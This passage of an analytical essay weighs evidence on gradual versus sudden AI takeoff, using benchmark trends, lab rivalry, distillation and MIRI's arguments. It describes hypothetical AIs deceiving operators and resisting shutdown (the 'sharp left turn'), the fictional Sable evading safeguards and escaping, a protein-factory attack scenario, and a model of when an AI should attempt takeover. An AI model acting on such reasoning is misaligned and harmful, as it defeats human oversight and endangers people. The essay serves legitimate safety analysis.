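OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 15 takes 2.3 doublings, and going to 40 takes 3.7, so a single generation of models brought progress that would have taken two to four years at the old rate.

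The estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of the problems that few were left to measure it with. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar figure of 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. This looks like a jump well beyond the earlier trend, but only in one component of ability. Models that write out their reasoning could already do tasks many times longer. Still, seven years of steady growth in an ability does not guarantee that the next release will follow the trend.

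### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

Steps of a few months, or even a few years, are still small compared with what people once imagined. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay criticizing the newly founded OpenAI, illustrates a "hard takeoff" with a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open since 1859, and has started building a ring around the sun.

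Alexander attributed the worry to Bostrom and others, but he also argued for it. He imagined a scale based on how much evolutionary work each level of intelligence had required, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly all the practical differences lie between 99.9 and 100. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles of a cow-level mind, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many as that. OpenAI's plan to share AI widely would then be useless, because an AI that nobody could control would follow so soon after the first useful one.

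On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But it came almost eight years after GPT-2, and anyone could follow the progress in between. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in July 2025. The last part was fast, taking only 16 months to go from a gold medal in a contest for school students to a proof of one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

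In the example, Alexander also expected an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to rebuild the solar system at about the same time, but these abilities turned out to be separate. In 2026 AI is superhuman in some parts of mathematics and still fails at tasks people find easy. This record is strong evidence against a sudden rise from animal-level to superhuman ability in everything at once, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI will acquire the abilities it still lacks.

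### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky had made a similar point with a picture he used in 2008. It shows a mouse and a chimpanzee some way along a line of intelligence, with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. Many readers took it to mean that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost immediately. When somebody wrote on social media in 2025 that the "tiny gap" in the picture had been completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism".

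In the discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that the picture was about how much intelligence is possible above the human level, not about dates. Yudkowsky confirmed that he was conceding only the time AI takes to get from apparently one level to apparently the other. He still thought this time was short, at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. In his view, AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also pointed out that he had won the Olympiad bet, which he called one of the few cases where his peers had clearly bet against him.

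Five years is much longer than the takeoff many people had expected, though it is short compared with the history of AI. One person who used to work at MIRI recalled understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought many of the predictions people around MIRI made at the time only made sense if that was true.

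Some participants defended the original picture by arguing that language models are a special case. They said these models quickly reach a roughly human level by imitating human writing, then slow down because text by brilliant people is much scarcer than text by ordinary people. Another participant thought the models' enormous store of knowledge was making up for mediocre intelligence. On either account, an AI that did not depend on imitation might still pass through the whole human range in a single training run.

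Others replied that measured progress had not slowed when models reached the human range. METR's data support them, since horizons have grown faster since 2024. Much of that growth came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own successes and failures and rely less on imitation. If imitation had been the main thing keeping progress gradual, this change should have been a good opportunity for a sudden break. Instead, the rate of progress roughly doubled.

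## Has any one developer gained a large lead?

The public evidence shows no large lead so far. OpenAI was clearly ahead in early 2023, but its rivals caught up over the next year or so. Since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held first place, usually with a competitor no more than a few months behind. This counts against the third claim in the local-takeoff premise, that one project would leave the others behind. But public rankings cover only the models that companies let outsiders test, and the leaders were further ahead of most other developers on harder tests in late 2026 than on earlier tests.

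### Changes at the top

OpenAI led with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. By 2022 Google and DeepMind had trained larger models that outscored GPT-3, though the public could not use them.

Comparable rankings begin in 2023 with Arena, a website that shows users two anonymous models' answers and asks which is better. Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. If one model scores *d* points more than another, the chance that a user prefers its answer is roughly

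1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, OpenAI's best model had a user-preference rating of 1,322 points in early 2023 and Google's had 1,117. With that 205-point lead, users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 76% of the time. By March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so users would prefer the top-rated model's answer over the fourth's only 53% of the time.

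Arena probably makes the leading models look more alike than they are, since two models can answer an everyday question equally well but differ greatly on hard research. Stanford HAI also cites evidence that developers can raise a model's score by adapting it to the site.

The lead also changes hands on the ECI, which uses benchmarks instead of votes. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. In Epoch AI's published scores, Google regained the lead with Gemini 3 Pro that November, for just over three weeks, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, for two weeks. Many of these leads were too small to be certain. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone was more than ten points wide.

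Anthropic has led most often since the middle of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. The table compares the top model with the best one from another developer in the index updates from June, July, 1 September, later in September, October and November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| 2026 | Highest score | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
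| June | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.5 (55) | 5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (61) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | 2 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 (61) | 5 |
| Later in September | Claude Fable 5.1 (53) | GPT-6 Astra (53) | 0 |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | 3 |

The scores fell in September because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, so only scores from the same update are comparable. Anthropic led by five points on 1 September but lost that lead as soon as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested by 4 September. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind the leader in late October, but Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60 and briefly tied with Opus 5.5 for first place on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*.

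Anthropic then made a larger advance with Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks earlier, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had shared first place, above Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 therefore beat the previous record by less than eight points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gain was equivalent to less than seven months of progress. Within about ten days, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

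Which model ranks first also depends on the test. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from valuable fields such as chip design and finance in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), though they thought it was bad at software engineering. In Artificial Analysis's October index, models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. An AI that was improving faster than all its rivals should eventually win nearly all such comparisons, and none has yet.

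### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

People often express the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford HAI calculated a gap of 2.7% for March 2026, when the best American model had 1,503 Arena points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's data include a gap of 0.4% in February 2025. Percentages of Arena scores mean very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the 2.7% gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote.

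Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months. The seven-month average covers a longer period, which may help explain why it is higher even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

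These estimates are also sensitive to the method. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier leader's exactly. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much this matters. It scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on 20 April 2026, and there are at least three ways to calculate its lag:

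- GPT-5, which was slightly weaker at 150.0, had come out eight and a half months earlier. Counting from a weaker model overestimates the lag.
- Gemini 3 Pro, which was slightly stronger at 153.5, had come out five months earlier. Counting from a stronger model underestimates it.
- GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best models available that day, scored 157.7. At 14 points a year, the 6.1-point difference is worth about five months.

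scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends to both groups and compare those. This avoids depending on one release date, but it assumes that progress between releases is smooth.

Open-weight models seem to lag much further behind on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind the best model and scored lower than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

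One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. But the gap was widest on two tests outside that 60%, one of expert knowledge and reasoning and the other of scientific research tasks. So the tests' difficulty probably matters more than their secrecy. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than any other model on one test, which covers complex work done through a computer's command line.

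Mantell and Stewart reported that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is short compared with the years it took to develop language models, but long enough for the leaders to release several new models.

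### What keeps rivals close

In 2008 Hanson expected the gaps between competitors to stay small if they shared standards, depended on each other's supplies and could find out what the others were doing. All of this has happened to some extent.

Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 on it. Competitors have also reproduced methods that a company kept secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched them on Arena, and published its training method. DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each problem, scored them by fixed rules and reinforced the better ones. DeepSeek probably benefited from knowing that reasoning models were possible and what they could do.

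Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired many researchers from its competitors. Meta's Arena scores had been flat since early 2025, but in April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155 on the ECI, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. The new staff may not fully explain this improvement, since Meta also had plenty of computing power.

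Most developers buy chips from Nvidia, and Google designs its own chips and rents them to rivals, including Anthropic. So a better chip usually reaches several companies at about the same time. Chinese developers benefit less because of American export controls. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

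Distillation lets a company learn directly from a competitor's model. The company sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

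People disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress it explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes analysts who also credited the companies' efficient use of limited computing power.

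How Chinese developers stay close matters for local takeoff because a company can distill only a model that it can query. If they rely mainly on distillation, American companies could increase their lead by limiting access to their best models. Limiting access would do much less if Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research.

### Are fewer developers keeping up?

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index. Google returned quickly, so such a ranking can change within weeks, but only a company with enormous resources could have returned that fast. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns leading. This competition makes it hard for any one Chinese company to pull away from the others, but it does not put any of them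 ahead of the Americans.

Not all of the leaders are releasing models faster, either. According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI released a major model about every four months in early 2025 (o1, o3 and GPT-5) and about every six weeks between November 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic released Opus models every ten to sixteen weeks from May 2025 to April 2026, with no comparable change. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement into smaller steps. GPT-5.1, for example, scored about the same as GPT-5.

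Leading companies also publish less about their work. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. DeepSeek's success with reasoning models shows that secrecy may delay competitors by only a few months. Secrecy could delay them longer if a method takes far more computing power to rediscover, or if nobody outside the company knows what the method has made possible.

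Anthropic has also restricted access to some of its strongest models. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders could not evaluate its successor, Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Competitors could not distill a model they had no access to. The public could eventually use the related Fable models, which have stronger safeguards, so the restriction only delayed competitors' access to most of these abilities.

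### How much do companies hold back?

Public rankings measure the best released models, which may be months older than the companies' best internal models. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model finished its initial training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. So when Google took first place on the ECI in March 2025, OpenAI had already announced a model that would beat Google's, although the released version may have differed from the one announced.

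Safeguards can hide some of a released model's ability too. If a prompt to Fable 5 looked dangerous, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. It probably had little effect on the overall score. If Fable 5 would have scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, its total would have risen by only 1.6 points. But the effect could be much larger on tests of the restricted abilities, such as cybersecurity.

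Unreleased models increase a company's real lead only if it holds back more than its competitors do. Suppose the leader's best released model is *g* months ahead, its best internal model is a further *h*₁ months ahead, and the rival's internal model is *h*₂ months ahead of what the rival has released. The real lead is then

*g* + *h*₁ − *h*₂.

If the public lead is two months and each company holds back four months of progress, the real lead is still two months. If the leader holds back seven months and the rival only one, the real lead is eight months.

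Outsiders rarely know either internal figure. GPT-4 and o3 suggest that a delay of several months is realistic. The public gaps between the leading companies are usually smaller than that, so the company that leads publicly might not lead internally. Competition gives companies a strong reason to release good models soon, because unreleased models don't bring in customers. That reason would be weaker for a company that could gain more by using a model privately, for example to speed up its own research.

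### Leads in months, capability and power

The ECI measures differences in capability directly, and researchers can convert these into months if they know how quickly scores are rising. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would equal 35 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. A short lead can therefore matter much more when progress is very rapid. So far, the leading developers have had short leads while progress has been moderate.

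Neither measure shows a developer's power, meaning its ability to get what it wants against opposition. That also depends on money, computing power, access to the physical world and others' ability to stop it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A company can have the best AI and still be unable to replace its own staff, let alone overpower a government.

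A model that trails on benchmarks can still be dangerous. In October, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 was 26 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Anthropic or OpenAI could probably build such attacks more quickly, but anyone with $1,000 and a copy of GLM-5.3 could now attempt one.

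## Why does MIRI hold that the critical break is still ahead?

MIRI's leaders mostly accept that AI progress has looked gradual so far, but they think the dangerous part is still to come. Their reply to the gradualists starts from the fact that no AI has yet been able to overpower humanity, so years of steady progress by closely matched labs can't directly show what will happen when one can.

They made this case mainly in two essays from 2022 and a book from 2025. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), concentrated on a problem he thought almost nobody was working on. Together they wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public and published a large online supplement to it. These works contain three arguments that people often run together:

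- An AI's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not.
- AI may cross a threshold and become strong enough to overpower people, even if everything developers put into it grows smoothly.
- However gradually AI improves, there will be a first time that failure is fatal, and no earlier test can have the same stakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask for a perfectly aligned AI. Yudkowsky would accept one that performed a single enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he doubts that they can find the textbook's methods on their own quickly and without fatal mistakes.

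### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team's AI will eventually start to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would then threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It would not need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without evolving to build rockets. He calls this change in ability a "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's good behavior to fail at the same time.

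He illustrates it with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue the goals their operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well, so OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one of the AIs takes the sharp left turn. Its habits of accurate reasoning carry over to the new fields, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not, and it starts deceiving its operators when that is useful.

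Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions in many different settings, so training keeps pushing it towards the same general methods of finding out what is true. But many goals can lead to the same behavior during training. If an AI's goals fit the tests but differ from what people want everywhere else, nothing exposes the error until the AI leaves the test settings. Soares adds that good reasoning works against some safety training, because an AI with almost any goal will notice, if it thinks clearly, that it can't achieve that goal after being shut down.

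Both rely on human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favored whatever spread people's genes, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex, and who invented contraception once they were clever enough. Yudkowsky stresses that this happened late in a human takeoff of about 50,000 years. He notes that people were still fairly well aligned with natural selection after farming began, some 40,000 years in. Then technology advanced very quickly, and many of the links between what people wanted and what spread their genes broke at once. Alignment methods that seem reliable for most of AI's development might similarly fail together near the end.

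*AGI Ruin* also gives a rough argument about which problems developers will see in time. One alignment problem of superintelligence is that an AI may deliberately look better behaved than it is. If this problem appears at about the median point among all such problems, about half of the others will first appear after it, in systems that might already be hiding things from their developers.

Later in June 2022, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought natural selection was a weak analogy for AI training, which developers can shape deliberately, and suggested animal breeding as a better one. If someone had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect them to have those traits across the whole range of present human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully kept the breeding program going,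 he thought it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, criticized the analogy in 2023 on different grounds. Evolution changes genes only once a generation, while each brain learns constantly and loses most of what it learned at death. When humans began passing on their knowledge, they could suddenly use a huge amount of learning that other animals lose. Pope argued that AI training has no similar loss to fix, because developers directly adjust the network that does the thinking and already train it on humanity's accumulated writing. He made exceptions for AIs that do AI research and AIs that seek out their own training data.

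In his essay, Soares listed both kinds of objection, that natural selection is unintelligent and that culture explains human success, but chose not to argue with them there. He granted that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than evolution did. In a follow-up essay, he reviewed other researchers' proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem.

Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than abilities. People write a great deal about what they value, and it is usually easier to recognize a good outcome than to bring one about, so an AI might learn human values well before it learned to reshape the world. Byrnes, who is mostly pessimistic himself, traces part of the disagreement to how much each side expects AIs to learn without supervision. Language models have so far learned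 under fairly close supervision, which may partly explain why gradualists have had a better experience with them than Soares expected with more powerful systems.

One reader of Byrnes's review defended that experience, arguing that developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever is missing to the training data before the next step. The reader admitted that recursive self-improvement could ruin this argument, especially with no human involved. In the discussion of the review, Byrnes summarized the reader's view, uncharitably by his own description, as optimism that no sharp left turn would ever happen because none had happened yet.

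The lack of a sharp left turn so far is still some evidence that one won't happen. Language models have become useful in many fields without their developers losing control of them. But Soares was describing an AI that could master several sciences well enough to threaten everyone, and no current model can do that. So this is much stronger evidence against an early sharp left turn than against a late one.

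### Smooth inputs and sudden effects

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but deny that this makes the consequences predictable. They return to Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which a little more uranium is enough to cross the threshold.

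Yudkowsky and Soares again cite the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has such thresholds. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually and gained no new main parts. Nobody knows which change made science and technology possible, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar change. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI might need only a similar increase in model size, or it might need a new design and another decade of research. Perhaps AIs lack only a good long-term memory, and the first company to provide one will leave its rivals behind.

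The supplement's own figures make the simplest version of this less likely. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, equivalent to repeating the increase in size from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's five or six times. None of these increases produced a break like the one between the two species. Weights are not equivalent to brain tissue, and size may not be what AIs are missing, so a threshold could still lie ahead. But if it could be anywhere, there is little reason to expect it in the next few years in particular.

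Whether an AI could overthrow humanity also depends on how people and other AIs respond. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, made this point in a debate with MIRI's Max Harms about her review of the book. She therefore doubted that any fixed level of intelligence would let an AI take over the world. She expected a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but still can't defeat everyone. Biologists she had asked were very skeptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios without many slow physical experiments.

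Yudkowsky thinks such obstacles look larger than they are. In his standard example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds deadly machines. He recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and says they ask less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. AlphaFold's success is a fair warning against confident claims that AI can't do something. But predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller achievement than designing a working protein factory on the first try, and AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements.

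### The argument over Sable

In the book's story, a fictional company called Galvanic sets its AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. By the end, Sable has found a way around its safeguards and made a plan to escape, and it goes on to take over the world. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argued that MIRI's case needs a radical break of this kind, though the book barely explains why one should happen.

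Max Harms (2025) answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately left an intelligence explosion out of the story until after Sable controls the planet, to show that the danger doesn't depend on one. In the discussion that followed, Collier agreed that she had overstated their position. She still thought the story required a large discontinuity, because in a single night Sable gains the ability to improve itself and carry out a takeover.

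Another reader disagreed. Sable's advantages come from three engineering advances, and the reader thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could be described in much the same way. GPT-5 had learned to use external tools, practised reasoning on a wide range of problems, and trained on data from other AIs. The reader thought the story was somewhat more abrupt than the most likely future, but didn't need any technology to appear from nowhere.

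Collier's best argument was her reply that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, then what people learned from controlling those models should help them control Sable. If that knowledge is useless, something must have changed radically. MIRI can avoid this choice only by showing that a small change in an AI's ability can make its developers' earlier tests much less useful. It tries to show this with the argument about the first critical try.

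### A first critical try on a gradual path

Even if AI improves slowly for twenty years and everybody sees it coming, at some point there will still be a critical first try, when people can no longer correct a fatal mistake. *AGI Ruin* gives several examples of AIs past this point, including one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, compares this to testing a colleague, Bob, before making him dictator. You could make Bob the pretend dictator of a small town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behavior about what he would do with an army. An AI that can't take over is in the same position. Developers could try to convince a weaker AI that it had a real chance to take over, but they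 would then be testing an AI foolish enough to believe them, and its more capable successor would not be that foolish.

A good theory of how AIs think could connect the tests to the real situation. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody could test the theory in the real situation beforehand. Newton's mechanics passed a great many tests and still fails near the speed of light.

This argument doesn't depend on there being a single leading project. Harms wrote that several AIs might take off roughly in parallel, although he believed Yudkowsky's default guess was that a very rapid takeoff would let the first one seize everything. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other and not with people. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *What if AI is developed only slowly* that their "predictions are about endpoints, not pathways," so in their view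 slow progress doesn't remove the problem either.

Christiano agreed in 2022 that people have to get the first critical try right, but he objected that Yudkowsky often went from that to claiming that people can't learn much from experiments beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a great deal, partly from small-scale models of alignment failures. He worried most that nothing would force companies to use what they learned, since an AI can be profitable long before anyone has solved alignment.

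In her review, Collier went further and wrote that continuous progress gives people more than one chance. Harms replied by comparing the problem to an asteroid heading for Earth, with time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one chance. Harms agreed that a long, slow period of working with weaker AIs would be valuable, but he thought it would let people practice only on easier versions of the problem, without giving them experience of the real one.

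Harms is right about the number of attempts. But how frightening that should be depends on how closely the last AI too weak to take over resembles the first one strong enough, and gradual progress makes them more alike. The two could have nearly the same design, training and abilities. The remaining difference is that the stronger one has a real opportunity to take over. For the critical try to be as hard as MIRI thinks, that opportunity has to change an AI's behavior in ways that developers could not have found in its predecessor.

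Some critics doubt that there will be a critical try. One participant in the discussion with Harms compared AI to a population of genetically engineered people who become a little more capable with each generation. They would gradually acquire more money, jobs and influence, and nobody would ever build "the" superhuman who takes over. Similarly, companies could keep releasing imperfect AIs and fixing what went wrong. Another participant replied that people might pass the point of no return without any warning, long before a visible takeover.

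*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong essay, develops that worry. It grants most of the optimists' assumptions about a slow takeoff but still concludes that people must solve some hard alignment problems early in it. One of its questions is how long AIs would go on respecting the property of people who, to them, move as slowly as plants. Such a takeoff would go badly for almost everyone even though it would be neither sudden nor local.

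### Would there be warnings?

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, complained that the book discusses accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but none of the successes. He also discussed the book's image of a ladder in the dark, on which each rung brings a larger reward but the top one, which nobody can see, explodes and kills everybody. Barak thought experience with AI so far did not suggest a world like that.

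A reader answered in the comments that there might well be warnings. An AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it soon. But an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a situation that no earlier failure had tested.

A simple model shows when to expect such a warning. Let *p* be an AI's chance of succeeding if it attempts a takeover now, and *w* its chance of getting what it wants if it waits. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, it should try when *p* > *w*. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has a low *w*, so it may try while *p* is also low. If it expects to stay in use and grow stronger, *w* is high, and people might see no attempt until one was very likely to succeed.

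Warnings are useful only if people act on them. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and developers carry on as before, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Gradual progress makes early, clumsy attempts more likely, which is an advantage over a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't determine how companies and governments respond.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who also reviewed the book, thought sudden, very large leaps in intelligence now looked unlikely, even if AI went from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argued from MIRI's side that nobody should be more than 90% confident that all the optimists' assumptions are true, which leaves at least a 10% chance that racing to build superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill replied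 that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin and that he had not argued against one. He also denied believing that everything will be fine as long as present trends continue.

Collier took a similar position. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of catastrophe unacceptably high, but not with one that called catastrophe inevitable. Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that its conclusion is certain, and said that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky. The argument from a first critical try gives good reason to worry about a gradual takeoff, but by itself it doesn't show that people are almost sure to fail.

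### Byrnes's different kind of AI

Byrnes, who expects a simpler and far more powerful kind of AI to replace language models, reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's original one, but for different reasons. In *Foom and Doom 1* he suggested that getting to superintelligence from an AI that seems barely relevant might take zero to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about the next few years, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

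Byrnes bases this view on the human brain. He believes that most of its intelligence comes from the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building it have to fit into a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and computers with the same unmodified design. He guesses that an AI using a similar method could be trained to human level and run on about one gaming graphics chip. If so, a small team could overtake companies with enormous data centers.

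Byrnes admits that inventors rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years and then suddenly find it. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubted that a simple core would mean quick development. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers still needed many years to work it out, and the brain looked far more complicated to him. Developers would have a worse version of Byrnes's method before a complete one, and they might combine it with language models. Someone with a huge data center could also get an inefficient version working long before the method ran on a single chip. Greenblatt therefore expected even a new kind of AI to take some time to pass through the human range.

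Other readers questioned the timing. One wrote that if language models stall, that is a reason to relax, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a very long time without finding its core method. Another replied that computing power had only recently become cheap enough to try. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. On those grounds alone, this reader would not have put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

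Byrnes also argued that language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge because they learn by imitating human writing. That argument now looks much weaker, since language models trained by reinforcement learning have proved important new theorems. A much more efficient kind of AI may still be possible. But as language models get stronger, they become more likely to help find it, in which case the companies that own the best ones would probably know first.

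### Did the reply come before the evidence?

Most of MIRI's reply predates the gradual progress it addresses. In 2008 Yudkowsky was already using the chain-reaction analogy and allowing for a two-year takeoff, and in his 2021 exchange with Christiano he allowed for dozens of competing companies. The reply would deserve little credit if MIRI had expected a sudden local takeoff and begun to talk about thresholds only after progress turned out to be gradual.

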